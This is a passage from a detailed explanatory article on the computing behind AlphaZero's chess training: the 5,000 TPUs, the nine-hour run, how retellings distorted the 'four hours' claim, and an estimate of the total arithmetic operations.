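# How much computing was behind AlphaZero's claim to have learned chess in hours

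## What did DeepMind say about training AlphaZero in hours?

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced it in December 2017. DeepMind said that the program, starting with only the rules of chess, had overtaken Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, after four hours of training. That figure is accurate, but it measures elapsed time, and about 5,000 specialised chips were running throughout those hours.

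### Stockfish and AlphaZero

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and picks a move. Traditional engines have an evaluation function, which scores a position, and a search, which looks ahead for the move with the best outcome against good replies. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, describes how the engine Stockfish did both at the time. Its evaluation was a weighted sum of features chosen by people, such as piece values, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, with weights tuned both manually and automatically. Its search used many chess-specific shortcuts along with alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line of play once it is provably worse than an alternative. On 64 processor threads, it searched 70 million positions a second. Stockfish had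 won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and no human could compete with it. IBM's Deep Blue, an engine of broadly similar design, had already beaten the human world champion in 1997.

AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of the handmade evaluation. For a position s, the network returns (p, v) = f(s), where p gives a probability for each possible move and v estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). A Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of continuations, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The search gives priority to moves that have a high probability in p, have turned out well so far and have seldom been tried. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, then picked a move with a probability proportional to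 the number of simulations that had tried it. Each finished game provided its result z and, for each position, the proportions π in which the search had tried the various moves. The training procedure then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term shrinks as v gets closer to z, the second shrinks as p gets closer to π, and the last discourages very large parameters. AlphaZero played its next games with the updated network and never trained on human games.

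Wall-clock time is the time that passes during a run, regardless of how many chips are working. AlphaZero used TPUs (tensor processing units), chips that Google designed for neural-network arithmetic. First-generation TPUs could only run networks that were already trained, while second-generation TPUs could also train them. In one hour of wall-clock time, 5,000 identical chips can perform up to 5,000 times as many operations (individual additions or multiplications) as one chip.

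### The wording of the claim

The headlines came from a sentence by Silver and colleagues, who wrote that in chess AlphaZero "outperformed *Stockfish* after just 4 hours (300k steps)". Each step adjusted the network once, using a batch of 4,096 positions. The whole run took 9 hours and 700,000 steps, and produced 44 million games. The four-hour mark therefore came a little before the middle of the run, at 44 per cent of the time and 43 per cent of the steps, which suggests that the steps went by at a fairly even pace.

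After four hours of training, or about 300,000 steps, AlphaZero's estimated Elo rating rose above Stockfish's. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their expected score, and equal ratings predict an even result. To estimate the ratings, Silver and colleagues had versions of AlphaZero from different points in the run play each other and Stockfish at one second per move. They based Stockfish's rating on a publicly available value.

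That statement is narrower than what most readers would take "AlphaZero beat Stockfish after four hours" to mean. Silver and colleagues used the fully trained program, which had trained for nine hours, in the published matches. In the preprint's 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155, drew 839 and lost 6.

One second a move is very fast for chess, but there is mild evidence that Stockfish would not have stayed ahead for longer at a slower pace. When Silver and colleagues varied the thinking time, AlphaZero gained more from the extra seconds than Stockfish did. However, that comparison did not test the four-hour network separately. Draws are also so common in high-level chess that they compress the ratings, which makes the exact moment of overtaking somewhat uncertain, so four hours is probably best treated as an approximate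 figure.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* in December 2018. It kept both chess milestones and added that independent training runs had all reached similar performance, which makes it unlikely that the first result was luck.

| | Silver and colleagues, preprint, 2017 | Silver and colleagues, *Science*, 2018 |
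|---|---|---|
| Chips playing the training games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 5,000 first-generation TPUs |
| Chips updating the network | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Stockfish overtaken | 4 hours, 300,000 steps | 4 hours, 300,000 steps |
| Full chess run | 9 hours, 700,000 steps | about 9 hours, 700,000 steps |
| AlphaZero's machine in the match | 4 TPUs | 4 first-generation TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
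| Stockfish's machine in the match | 64 threads | 44 CPU cores |
| Time allowed in the match | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |

The only difference in the training set-up for chess is that the number of second-generation TPUs fell from 64 to 16. The main text of the *Science* paper gives the new figure without comment. The change reduces the total from 5,064 chips to 5,016, which is less than one per cent. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer-Go mailing list, Yamashita (2019) compared the training statistics in the two papers and found those for chess identical, though the Go run had grown from 34 hours to 13 days.

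A third figure, 24 hours, comes from the preprint's abstract, where Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero had reached a superhuman level in all three games within that time. The *Science* abstract includes no time limit. The revised Go run took 30 hours to pass its first benchmark, so the 24-hour claim would no longer have held for all three games. For chess, 24 hours was only ever a loose upper bound.

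### What the retellings changed

Both papers give the number of chips in the main text, beside the number of training steps, and the 5,000 TPUs appear before the sentence about four hours. Later accounts left the chips out, including one from DeepMind. In *AlphaZero*, the company's post accompanying the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) give the 4 hours, the 9 hours and the match hardware down to the CPU cores, but don't mention the chips used for training.

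Writers elsewhere often muddled the hours as well. *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch* (Crowder, 2018), a short item in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that all 44 million training games were played in four hours. They took nine hours, and at an even pace about 20 million would have been played in the first four. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) wrote that AlphaZero spent four hours learning chess and preparing for its match with Stockfish, but the program in that match had trained for more than twice as long. Harari did not mention the chips in the passage, and he treated chess as an early warning of what might happen to human work in other fields.

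The business-technology site Verdict put all 700,000 steps into four hours and explained them as "mini games of chess". A step is an update to the network, and the run produced about 63 games for each one. Yet Verdict also gave the 5,000 TPUs, distinguished them from the four that played the match, and made the hardware the point of the article. On the amount of computing, its readers were better off than someone who had the hours exactly right and had never heard of the chips. (Verdict then went too far in the other direction, crediting the hardware with the whole achievement. A large number of chips can explain why the training was quick. It cannot explain why the method worked.)

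Another mistake is to say that AlphaZero took four hours to learn the rules of chess, as Dockrill does in *Google’s AI has mastered all the chess knowledge in history*. A news story that Garry Kasparov's website reposted, *AlphaZero AI beats champion chess program after teaching itself in four hours*, says the same. AlphaZero had the rules from the start, as its only chess knowledge, and spent the hours learning to play well. It needed the rules to work out the positions in its search and to score finished games.

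Buchner (2025), in *Rotated Bitboards in FUSc# and Reinforcement Learning in Computer Chess and Beyond*, says AlphaZero reached superhuman play after 4 hours and about 20 million games, and beat Stockfish after 9 hours and 44 million. The arithmetic is sound, but Buchner confuses overtaking Stockfish in rating with winning the match. By the preprint's ratings, AlphaZero was already ahead of Stockfish at 4 hours, and the version that won the match had trained for 9. This matters because Buchner is interested in how many games a program needs in order to learn, and the figure given for drawing level with Stockfish is more than double the right one.

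The story is still changing as people retell it. In *Hassabis on AI* (2026), an article on the news page of the chess-software company ChessBase, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls watching the network learn over a single day. He could just about compete with it by lunchtime, but by tea time it was better than every grandmaster, and by dinner it was better than the world champion. The account does not mention hardware. According to ChessBase's summary, the program also improved over 16 or 17 generations, with 100,000 games used to train each new version. Seventeen generations would make 1.7 million games, about 4 per cent of the 44 million in the published run. AlphaZero also did not learn in generations, but continually updated a single network. The numbers may come from another experiment or from a simplified explanation.

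Some outlets reported the training time correctly. In December 2018, the chess site chess24 wrote that AlphaZero had needed 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, "just 4 hours (of 9 in total)", to start beating Stockfish.

Mistaking four hours for the length of the whole run understates the training time by a factor of 2.25. Assuming that the training ran on a single chip is a much larger mistake, because it understates the number of chips by a factor of about 5,000.

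### Training hardware and playing hardware

There was also an argument at the time about the hardware used in AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, which is a separate issue from how much computing went into training AlphaZero. AlphaZero played on a single machine with four TPUs, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. When the *Science* paper appeared, ChessBase recalled that many in the chess world had called the match unfair, complaining that AlphaZero had played on a "supercomputer" and that the conditions had crippled Stockfish.

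The hardware used for training is easy to confuse with the hardware used for play, because both included TPUs. ChessBase's *The future is here AlphaZero learns chess* (2017), published the day after the preprint, said that DeepMind's latest Go program had used only four processors "to create the program", where an earlier version had used 48. Four was the number of TPUs the latest program used to play. A reader who applied that figure to chess would have underestimated the training hardware by a factor of more than a thousand.

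The *Science* paper answered much of the complaint about the match. Stockfish now had 44 CPU cores, as in the engine championship, and a time limit that let it choose how long to spend on each move. According to ChessBase, it also had 32 gigabytes of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. (ChessBase puts the original allowance at 32 megabytes, but the preprint gives 1 gigabyte.) Silver and colleagues also described a first-generation TPU as roughly as fast at running a network as Nvidia's Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. AlphaZero's machine in the match was therefore roughly on a par with four high-end graphics cards, which is powerful but not what most people would call a supercomputer.

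AlphaZero and Stockfish could not compete on strictly equal hardware, because Stockfish couldn't use TPUs and AlphaZero's network ran poorly without them or similar chips. Silver and colleagues instead handicapped AlphaZero by giving it a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It still won, while searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. This is fairly strong evidence that the four TPUs did not decide the match.

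AlphaZero's network took nine hours to train on 5,000 TPUs, regardless of the hardware it later used to play Stockfish. In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues began the sentence about the 5,000 chips with "During training only", a qualification missing from the preprint.

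## How did 5,000 TPUs turn years of computing into hours?

AlphaZero's training consisted almost entirely of playing chess games, and many games could be played at the same time. DeepMind therefore split them among 5,000 TPUs, while a much smaller group of chips updated the network. A single TPU would have taken about five years to play the same games.

### The training loop

DeepMind published AlphaZero's training program as pseudocode, which shows the logic but will not run as it stands. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind, posted the settings in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. The program has 5,000 actors (num_actors = 5000), processes that play training games. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play, so each actor presumably had one TPU.

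An actor fetches the latest version of the network and plays a whole game against itself, running 800 simulations before each move. A game that reaches 512 moves counts as a draw. The actor adds the finished game to the replay buffer, a store of recent games, then fetches the latest version of the network again and starts another game.

Meanwhile, the learner, the process that updates the network, runs the 700,000 training steps, each on 4,096 positions drawn at random from the buffer. Every 1,000 steps, it saves a new version of the network for the actors to use. Over nine hours, that is about 22 steps a second and a new version every 46 seconds.

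The settings give the buffer size as one million (window_size = 1e6), but Lai's post doesn't include the unit. A million games would be about 12 minutes of play, because the actors finished an average of 1,360 games a second. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a later study of the program, describes a buffer of the previous million positions, which would be only about 8 seconds of play. Games seem the more likely unit for the 2017 run. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind generalised into AlphaZero, had a buffer of 500,000 games, according to *ELF OpenGo* (2019) by Tian, Ma and colleagues, who rebuilt AlphaZero for Go at Facebook.

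### Why self-play divides so well

Each actor plays independently of the other 4,999. It receives a copy of the network before it starts and sends back the record of each game when it finishes, so the chips exchange little data and rarely wait. Doubling the number of actors therefore roughly doubles the number of games played in the same time.

However, all the actors use the same network, so they would all play the same game if they always chose the move that looked best. To vary the games, each actor mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25 per cent, and picks its moves partly by chance.

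A single game is much harder to divide. Each move depends on the one before, and each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to decide which moves to explore. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured what happens when a program like AlphaZero runs several simulations at once. With 1,000 simulations per move, running 16 at a time made a match about 11 times as fast. The program's rating fell by 45 Elo points, which is within the margin of error. With 100 simulations per move, the loss was about 235 points, because a short search has less chance to make up for badly chosen simulations. Playing separate games at the same time does not cause this loss.

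Playing the games also takes nearly all the computation. An actor runs 800 simulations to produce one training position, and most of them need an evaluation by the network. The learner drew 700,000 × 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion, while the actors produced roughly 4 billion. The learner used each position less than once on average, and because it drew them at random, it would have missed about half of them. Training on a position takes more computation than evaluating one, but nowhere near 800 times as much, so DeepMind needed thousands of chips for the actors and only a few dozen for the learner. Tian and colleagues, who ran 1,600 simulations per move, similarly used 2,000 GPUs (graphics processing units) for playing and 8 for training.

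A program whose games take less computing to produce can have the opposite balance, with more hardware for learning than for self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) presents QZero, a Go program that used one GPU for self-play and six for the learner. QZero's training records contain no search results, which suggests that its games took little computing.

The actors and learner don't have to run at the same time. The version of AlphaZero in *Pgx* (2023), a collection of fast game simulators, can train on a single GPU by alternating between self-play and learning.

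### What limits the division

Adding more actors would have shortened AlphaZero's run only up to a point, because the 700,000 training steps have to happen in order. Each step starts from the network the previous one produced. With 50,000 TPUs playing, the buffer would have received ten times as many games, but the learner would still have taken about 22 steps a second. More varied and more recent games might have made each step somewhat more useful, but not enough to cut the run from nine hours to 54 minutes.

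In a smaller system, the learner may have to wait for the actors. Braun trained a chess program on eight GPUs and let the learner use each new position four times on average. A block of 500 training steps therefore required 256,000 new positions, and the learner paused until the actors had generated them.

Braun's actors and learner also competed for the same GPUs. Keeping 32 actors active during training instead of 8 increased the search rate by 47 per cent but slowed the learner by 57 per cent. Braun estimated that this made the full cycle of playing and learning only 5 per cent shorter. In another experiment, skipping about 14 per cent of the search made the cycle only about 3 per cent faster, because most of the skipped work had been running while the learner was busy. DeepMind avoided the competition by giving the learner its own chips, but speeding up either half still helped only until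 the other half became the bottleneck.

Another limit is that games can become outdated. The learner keeps changing the network while an actor plays, so a finished game may come from an old version. According to the AlphaZero guide for OpenSpiel, a library of games and learning algorithms, running too many actors for the available hardware makes each game take longer, which leaves the data more out of date.

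OpenAI ran into this problem with its program for the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the program at first played each whole game with one version of the network. By the time the data reached the learner, that version was at least an hour old. OpenAI found that training slowed, sometimes severely, when the data were more than a few versions old, and it began sending data to the learner during the game.

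AlphaZero was probably less sensitive to this. Its learner trains on game results and search proportions, which are still useful when they come from a slightly weaker network. If the buffer held a million games, it covered about 16 versions of the network, so DeepMind evidently accepted some outdated data. DeepMind had also removed a delay found in AlphaGo Zero, where a new network had to win at least 55 per cent of 400 test games before the actors could use it. AlphaZero's actors could use each new version immediately. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the actors for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, updated even more often, every 500 learner steps.

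### The total in chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, also called a TPU-hour when the chip is a TPU. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran gives the totals for AlphaZero's chess run.

| | Until AlphaZero overtook Stockfish | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Self-play on 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 20,000 TPU-hours | 45,000 TPU-hours |
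| The same self-play on one TPU | about 2.3 years | about 5.1 years |
| Learning on 64 second-generation TPUs (preprint) | 256 TPU-hours | 576 TPU-hours |
| Learning on 16 second-generation TPUs (*Science*) | 64 TPU-hours | 144 TPU-hours |

The self-play totals count all 5,000 TPUs as busy throughout, and the published figures suggest that they mostly were. Dividing 45,000 TPU-hours by 44 million games gives 3.7 seconds per game. Silver and colleagues report in the preprint that the thinking time during training was 40 milliseconds per move. At that speed, 3.7 seconds is enough for 92 half-moves (moves by one player), which is an ordinary length for a chess game. Braun's training games averaged about 104 half-moves.

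The 40 milliseconds also fit AlphaZero's speed in its match against Stockfish. It searched 80,000 positions a second on four TPUs, or 20,000 on each, so one TPU would take 40 milliseconds to run 800 simulations.

The figures for one TPU cover only the games, not the learner's work.

### What the chips could do

Google began using first-generation TPUs in its data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip, which has a grid of 65,536 small arithmetic units. In each clock cycle, a unit can multiply two 8-bit integers and add the product to a running total, which counts as two operations. The clock runs at 700 million cycles a second, so the chip's peak speed is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second.

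An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. That is usually precise enough for inference (running a trained network), but training at the time nearly always needed floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values.

Programs often run far below the TPU's peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second. Jouppi and colleagues measured speeds between 2.8 and 86 trillion on six of Google's networks. Multiplying AlphaZero's TPU time by the peak speed therefore gives only an upper limit on the arithmetic in its self-play.

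A first-generation TPU was a single chip on its own card, and the servers that Jouppi and colleagues tested had four each. At four per server, 5,000 TPUs would fill 1,250 servers. The servers' CPUs would also have done work, such as feeding positions to the TPUs, that a total in TPU-hours doesn't include.

Second-generation TPUs could also do floating-point arithmetic. Google offered them on boards of four chips, so "a TPU" could mean a chip or a board. This may explain why the preprint lists 64 second-generation TPUs and the *Science* paper lists 16, since 16 boards hold 64 chips, but neither paper confirms it. If the 64 were boards, the network was trained on 256 chips, still only about 5 per cent of the number used to play the games.

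Chess players had little sense of how fast the TPUs were. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* said that "a TPU is hard to quantify". Going by the *Science* paper's comparison with the Titan V graphics card, AlphaZero's self-play would have taken roughly five years on one such card, although Silver and colleagues cautioned that the two designs are not directly comparable. The comparison covers only inference, so it doesn't apply to the learner, which did the training.

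Without such a comparison, estimates had varied widely. In *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*, a TalkChess thread from December 2017, a user called Milos calculated that the training would take 1,000 years on one GTX 1080, a popular graphics card. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, estimated 34 years. Both assumed 5,000 TPUs running for 12 hours, although the chess run took 9. Their estimates differed because Milos assumed that a TPU was as fast as 150 GTX 1080s, while Coulom assumed it was as fast as 5.

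Milos defended the higher estimate by comparing the TPU's 92 trillion operations a second with 0.3 trillion for the GTX 1080. But 0.3 trillion is about the card's speed with 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than a neural network needs. The later comparison with the Titan V also supports Coulom's estimate, because the Titan V was one generation newer than the GTX 1080 and far less than 150 times as fast. Coulom's estimate comes to about 26 years when corrected to 9 hours of training.

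### Chips or method?

Soon after the preprint appeared, some commentators argued that the result was mainly a triumph of hardware. The technology analyst Brad Shimmin wrote an article titled *The Chess Dominance of Google's AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips Than About Brains*, though its argument is more modest than its title. Shimmin accepted that good engineering and software explained how AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, but attributed its learning chess in four hours to the "sheer, brute force" of 5,000 TPUs.

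Shimmin was largely right about the four hours. The same self-play would have taken more than two years on one TPU. Using thousands of chips also made it practical for DeepMind to repeat the full run, which would have taken five years each time on one TPU, and check that the result held up.

Shimmin nevertheless exaggerated what each chip could do. The article gave a TPU 225,000 predictions a second, against about 5,000 for an ordinary processor. Those figures match measurements by Jouppi and colleagues on a simple five-layer network, with a 7-millisecond limit on response time. AlphaZero's network was much more demanding, and each TPU searched only about 20,000 positions a second. The time limit, which doesn't apply to self-play, also put the ordinary processor at a disadvantage. Without the limit, the TPU was about 21 times as fast on the five-layer network, down from about 41 times. Jouppi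 and colleagues warned against summarising a chip's performance in predictions per second, because the number depends heavily on the network.

A more basic objection is that running more chips in parallel shortens training time without reducing the total computing. AlphaZero played about 20 million games before it overtook Stockfish. One TPU would have needed about as many games, and 5,000 may have needed slightly more because outdated versions of the network played some of them. The number of games a program needs and the computing each game takes depend mainly on the method.

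Lai, speaking personally in the TalkChess thread, took nearly the opposite position from Shimmin, saying that what mattered was the ideas and algorithms. He explained that DeepMind was not releasing AlphaZero's code because it was closely tied to Google's systems. Work by Tian and colleagues partly supports his view. They followed DeepMind's published descriptions, using Nvidia GPUs instead of TPUs, and produced a Go program whose early version beat four leading professionals by 20 games to 0. The method therefore did not depend on Google's chips, but it still needed a great many chips. Their main training run used 2,000 GPUs and took nine days to reach a superhuman level.

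Programs that changed the method provide better evidence of its importance. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reported a 50-fold reduction in computation over comparable programs, mostly from improvements to the training process and the network. Faster chips alone cannot explain this reduction, because it is in the amount of computing rather than the time taken.

DeepMind's own programs are harder to compare. Tian and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero took eight hours to match the Go strength AlphaGo Zero had reached in three days. In the preprint, however, eight hours is the time AlphaZero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the older program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and the *Science* paper gives 30 hours for the same milestone. Training times alone also don't show which program needed less computing, because the faster one may have used more chips. As Tian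 and colleagues also noted, DeepMind never said how much hardware AlphaGo Zero had used for self-play.

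## How many operations did the chess run take?

AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run took roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, nearly all of them in self-play. DeepMind gave no total in either paper, so this figure is an original calculation from the numbers it did publish. The true total could well be 50% lower or higher.

There are two ways to estimate the number of operations. One is to count the positions that the neural network evaluated and multiply by the arithmetic in each evaluation. The other is to multiply the chips' running time by their peak speed and by their utilisation, which is the share of that peak a program uses. According to *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI systems, counting is preferable where possible, because hardware estimates usually need a guess at the utilisation. DeepMind published enough about AlphaZero to try both methods.

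### Positions evaluated

In the preprint, Silver and colleagues give four statistics for the chess run: 44 million games, 9 hours, 800 simulations per move and 40 milliseconds of thinking time per move. Nine hours is 32,400 seconds, so 5,000 TPUs playing without a pause had time for

5,000 × 32,400 s ÷ 0.04 s ≈ 4.05 billion moves.

That gives 92 half-moves per game, the same as the calculation from chip-hours, assuming each TPU finished one move before starting the next. If each TPU had played two games at once, with every move still taking 40 milliseconds, the average game would have lasted 184 half-moves, which is hard to believe.

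The same calculation gives about 112 half-moves per game for shogi, which is reasonable. For Go, the preprint's figures give 146, which is rather short. Yamashita wondered whether the difference between the two papers' Go figures was a typo. The revised figures, 13 days and 140 million games, are more consistent with each other because they give 201 moves per game, a normal length for Go.

The length of the training games is uncertain. Most of the example games in the preprint last between 103 and 233 half-moves, but these are AlphaZero's wins against an opponent that was very hard to beat. Training games were probably shorter, because a losing player could resign. In the later training run in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 80 per cent of games were set to end early if a player's expected score fell to 5 per cent or less. But the first training games may have been long, because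 they were between nearly random players, who rarely give checkmate.

At 800 simulations per move, 4.05 billion moves require 3.24 trillion simulations. A simulation usually needs one network evaluation, so the starting estimate for evaluations is also 3.24 trillion.

### Positions per second

At 40 milliseconds per move, each TPU would have run 20,000 simulations a second in training, exactly a quarter of the 80,000 AlphaZero ran on four TPUs in the match. The shogi figures also agree exactly, with 80 milliseconds per move in training and 40,000 positions a second on four TPUs. The agreement is so exact that DeepMind may have calculated the thinking times from the search speeds, in which case it isn't independent evidence.

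The *Science* paper by Silver and colleagues gives a lower speed for chess than the preprint, 60,000 positions a second, and DeepMind (2018) gives the same number on its website. When a user on the TalkChess forum asked whether DeepMind had overclocked its TPUs the year before, Matthew Lai of DeepMind replied in *Alphazero news* that he believed the preprint's speeds came from the starting position, while the final paper's figures covered all the moves.

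Lai's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The speed for shogi rose from 40,000 to 60,000 between the two papers. If Lai is right, the average position was slower to search than the starting position in chess but faster in shogi, and he didn't say why. A shortage of CPU cores apparently wasn't the cause, since Lai wrote elsewhere in the thread that most of the match machine's cores were idle during play.

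If the lower speed also applied in training, each TPU ran 15,000 simulations a second and needed 53 milliseconds per half-move. The chips would have had time for about 3 billion half-moves, or 69 per game. That is short, but possible when losing players resign.

The calculation below uses the higher speed, 20,000 evaluations a second per TPU, as the main estimate and 15,000 as a low case. The higher speed is preferred partly because DeepMind kept the figure of 40 milliseconds in the *Science* paper, even though it revised the search speed. Also, with a minute per move in the match, AlphaZero could run 4.8 million simulations, 6,000 times as many as in training, and the average speed of such large searches may be a poor guide to the speed of one that stops at 800.

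### The arithmetic in one evaluation

AlphaZero's network takes in a chess position as a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. One plane marks the player's own pawns, for example, and another the opponent's knights. Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, which turn one stack of planes into another. A filter in such a layer computes a number for each square by taking the 3 × 3 block of squares around it on every incoming plane, multiplying each number there by a learned weight and adding up the results. AlphaZero's layers have 256 filters, each producing one new plane.

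*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a paper with DeepMind authors, describes a network with one convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks. Each block contains two convolutional layers and adds their output to the block's input. The Chess Programming Wiki also gives 19 blocks. DeepMind's charts list 20 blocks for AlphaGo Zero, whose network AlphaZero inherited, but that number evidently includes the first layer. If there were 20 residual blocks, the operation count would rise by only 5 per cent.

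Within a block, a layer has 256 incoming planes. Each of its 256 filters therefore does 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 multiplications for each of the 64 squares, and adds each product to a running total. A multiplication together with its addition is known as a multiply-add. One layer takes

64 × 256 × 2,304 ≈ 37.7 million multiply-adds,

and there are 38 such layers in the 19 blocks.

The network ends in two small branches called heads. The policy head produces the move probabilities on 73 planes, which cover 4,672 conceivable moves, and the value head estimates the result.

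| Part of the network | Multiply-adds per position |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 18 million |
| 19 residual blocks | 1,434 million |
| Policy head, allowing for one more full-size layer and a final one with 73 filters | 49 million |
| Value head | less than 0.1 million |
| Total | about 1.5 billion |

Epoch AI counts a multiply-add as two operations, as Jouppi and colleagues do for the TPU, so one evaluation takes about 3 billion operations. Comparing a count of multiply-adds with a chip speed in operations is an easy mistake, and it makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

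The table of formulas that Epoch AI provides for such counts can also mislead. For a convolutional layer, it gives 2 × H² × W² × C × D ÷ S², where H and W are the height and width of the input, C is the number of incoming planes, D is the number of filters and S is how far the filter moves at each step. This formula omits the size of the filter, so it is right for a filter as large as the board but gives a result about seven times too high for AlphaZero's 3 × 3 filters. AlphaZero's filters move one square at a time, so the correct formula for its layers is 2 × H × W × K² × C × D, where K is the width of the filter.

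The count also includes some multiplications by zero. When a filter is centred on a square at the edge of the board, part of its 3 × 3 block lies outside the board, and the network fills that part with zeros. Because the board is only 8 × 8, multiplications by zero make up 16 per cent of the multiplications. The usual convention is to count them, and a TPU's grid of multipliers normally carries them out like any others.

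### The total for self-play

Multiplying the two results gives

3.24 trillion evaluations × 3 billion operations ≈ 9.7 × 10²¹ operations.

The chess run took about 2.4 trillion operations per move and 220 trillion per game. Together, the 5,000 TPUs did about 300 million billion operations a second.

AI researchers often express such totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. AlphaZero's self-play comes to about 112 petaflop/s-days. By the time it overtook Stockfish, four hours into the run, it had used about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, or 50 petaflop/s-days, assuming a steady pace.

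The "flop" in the name stands for floating-point operation, which is not strictly accurate for AlphaZero because first-generation TPUs worked with integers. Epoch AI counts integer operations without adjusting for their lower precision, and the totals here are counted the same way.

Neither of DeepMind's papers gives the precision of the numbers used in self-play, but the speed strongly suggests it. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the TPU reaches full speed only when the weights and the numbers they multiply both have 8 bits. If one has 16 bits, the peak halves to 46 trillion operations a second, enough for about 15,300 evaluations. If both do, it halves again. A TPU that evaluated 20,000 positions a second must therefore have used 8-bit numbers for most of the work.

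### Could the chips have worked that fast?

At their peak speed, the 5,000 TPUs could have performed

5,000 × 92 trillion × 32,400 s ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations

in nine hours. The estimate for self-play is 65 per cent of that, or 60 trillion operations a second on each chip.

This is high. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large distributed training runs, which would put AlphaZero's self-play between 4.5 × 10²¹ and 7.5 × 10²¹ operations. But in those runs many chips update one network together and must keep exchanging data, while AlphaZero's self-play chips exchanged very little.

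Measurements on the TPU itself are more useful. Jouppi and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, CNN0 and CNN1. CNN0 ran at 86 trillion operations a second, 93 per cent of the peak, and CNN1 at 14.1 trillion, or 15 per cent. If AlphaZero's network had run as slowly as CNN1, self-play would have taken only 2.3 × 10²¹ operations in total.

AlphaZero's network has much more in common with CNN0, which is probably DeepMind's original AlphaGo. Jouppi and colleagues say only that one of the two networks is AlphaGo. But CNN0 processed eight inputs at a time and used each weight 2,888 times per batch, which is 361 times per input, and a Go board has 361 points.

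CNN1 was slow for reasons that mostly don't apply to AlphaZero. Some of its layers had too few planes to fill the TPU's 256 × 256 grid of arithmetic units, so about half of the units did no useful work even when the grid was active. It also had four fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight for every output, and the chip spent about 35 per cent of its time waiting for weights from memory. AlphaZero's layers have 256 incoming planes and 256 filters, which fit the grid exactly.

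The speed of 86 trillion operations a second excludes the time the TPU spent exchanging data with its host, the ordinary computer that controls it. For CNN0, this exchange added 51 per cent to the TPU's own working time. If none of it overlapped with the arithmetic, CNN0's effective speed was about 57 trillion operations a second. AlphaZero's 60 trillion is slightly above that, which seems about right for a tree search, in which the host keeps selecting new positions for the chip to evaluate.

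The speed at which a TPU reads its memory also limits how fast it can evaluate positions. AlphaZero's network has about 23 million weights, or 23 megabytes at 8 bits each. The TPU can read 34 gigabytes a second from its weight memory, so it can fetch the whole network about 1,450 times a second. To reach 20,000 evaluations a second, it must have evaluated at least 14 positions each time it fetched the weights. An actor could have collected these positions by running several simulations of the same search at once. The experiments with 16 simultaneous simulations in Braun's chess program suggest that this reduces playing strength only slightly in a search of about this size.

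Shogi and Go provide another test because AlphaZero used the same basic network for all three games. A larger board increases the arithmetic per evaluation but barely changes the number of weights.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares or points on the board | 64 | 81 | 361 |
| Thinking time per move in training | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Evaluations per second on each TPU | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
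| Operations per evaluation | 3.0 billion | 3.9 billion | about 16 billion |
| Operations per second on each TPU | 60 trillion | 39 trillion | about 65 trillion |
| Utilisation | 65% | 43% | about 70% |

A Go move took five times as long as a chess move and needed a little over five times as much arithmetic, as expected if arithmetic limited the speed. If fetching the weights had been the main limit, the two games would have taken similar times, assuming the chips evaluated the same number of positions at once. Shogi fits less well, because a move took twice as long as in chess but needed only 1.3 times as much arithmetic. Shogi's rules may have made more work for the host, but DeepMind didn't explain the difference.

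The Go result makes 65 per cent for chess more plausible, though it depends on the same kind of timing figure. CNN0 is better evidence because Jouppi and colleagues measured its speed directly.

### The learner's share

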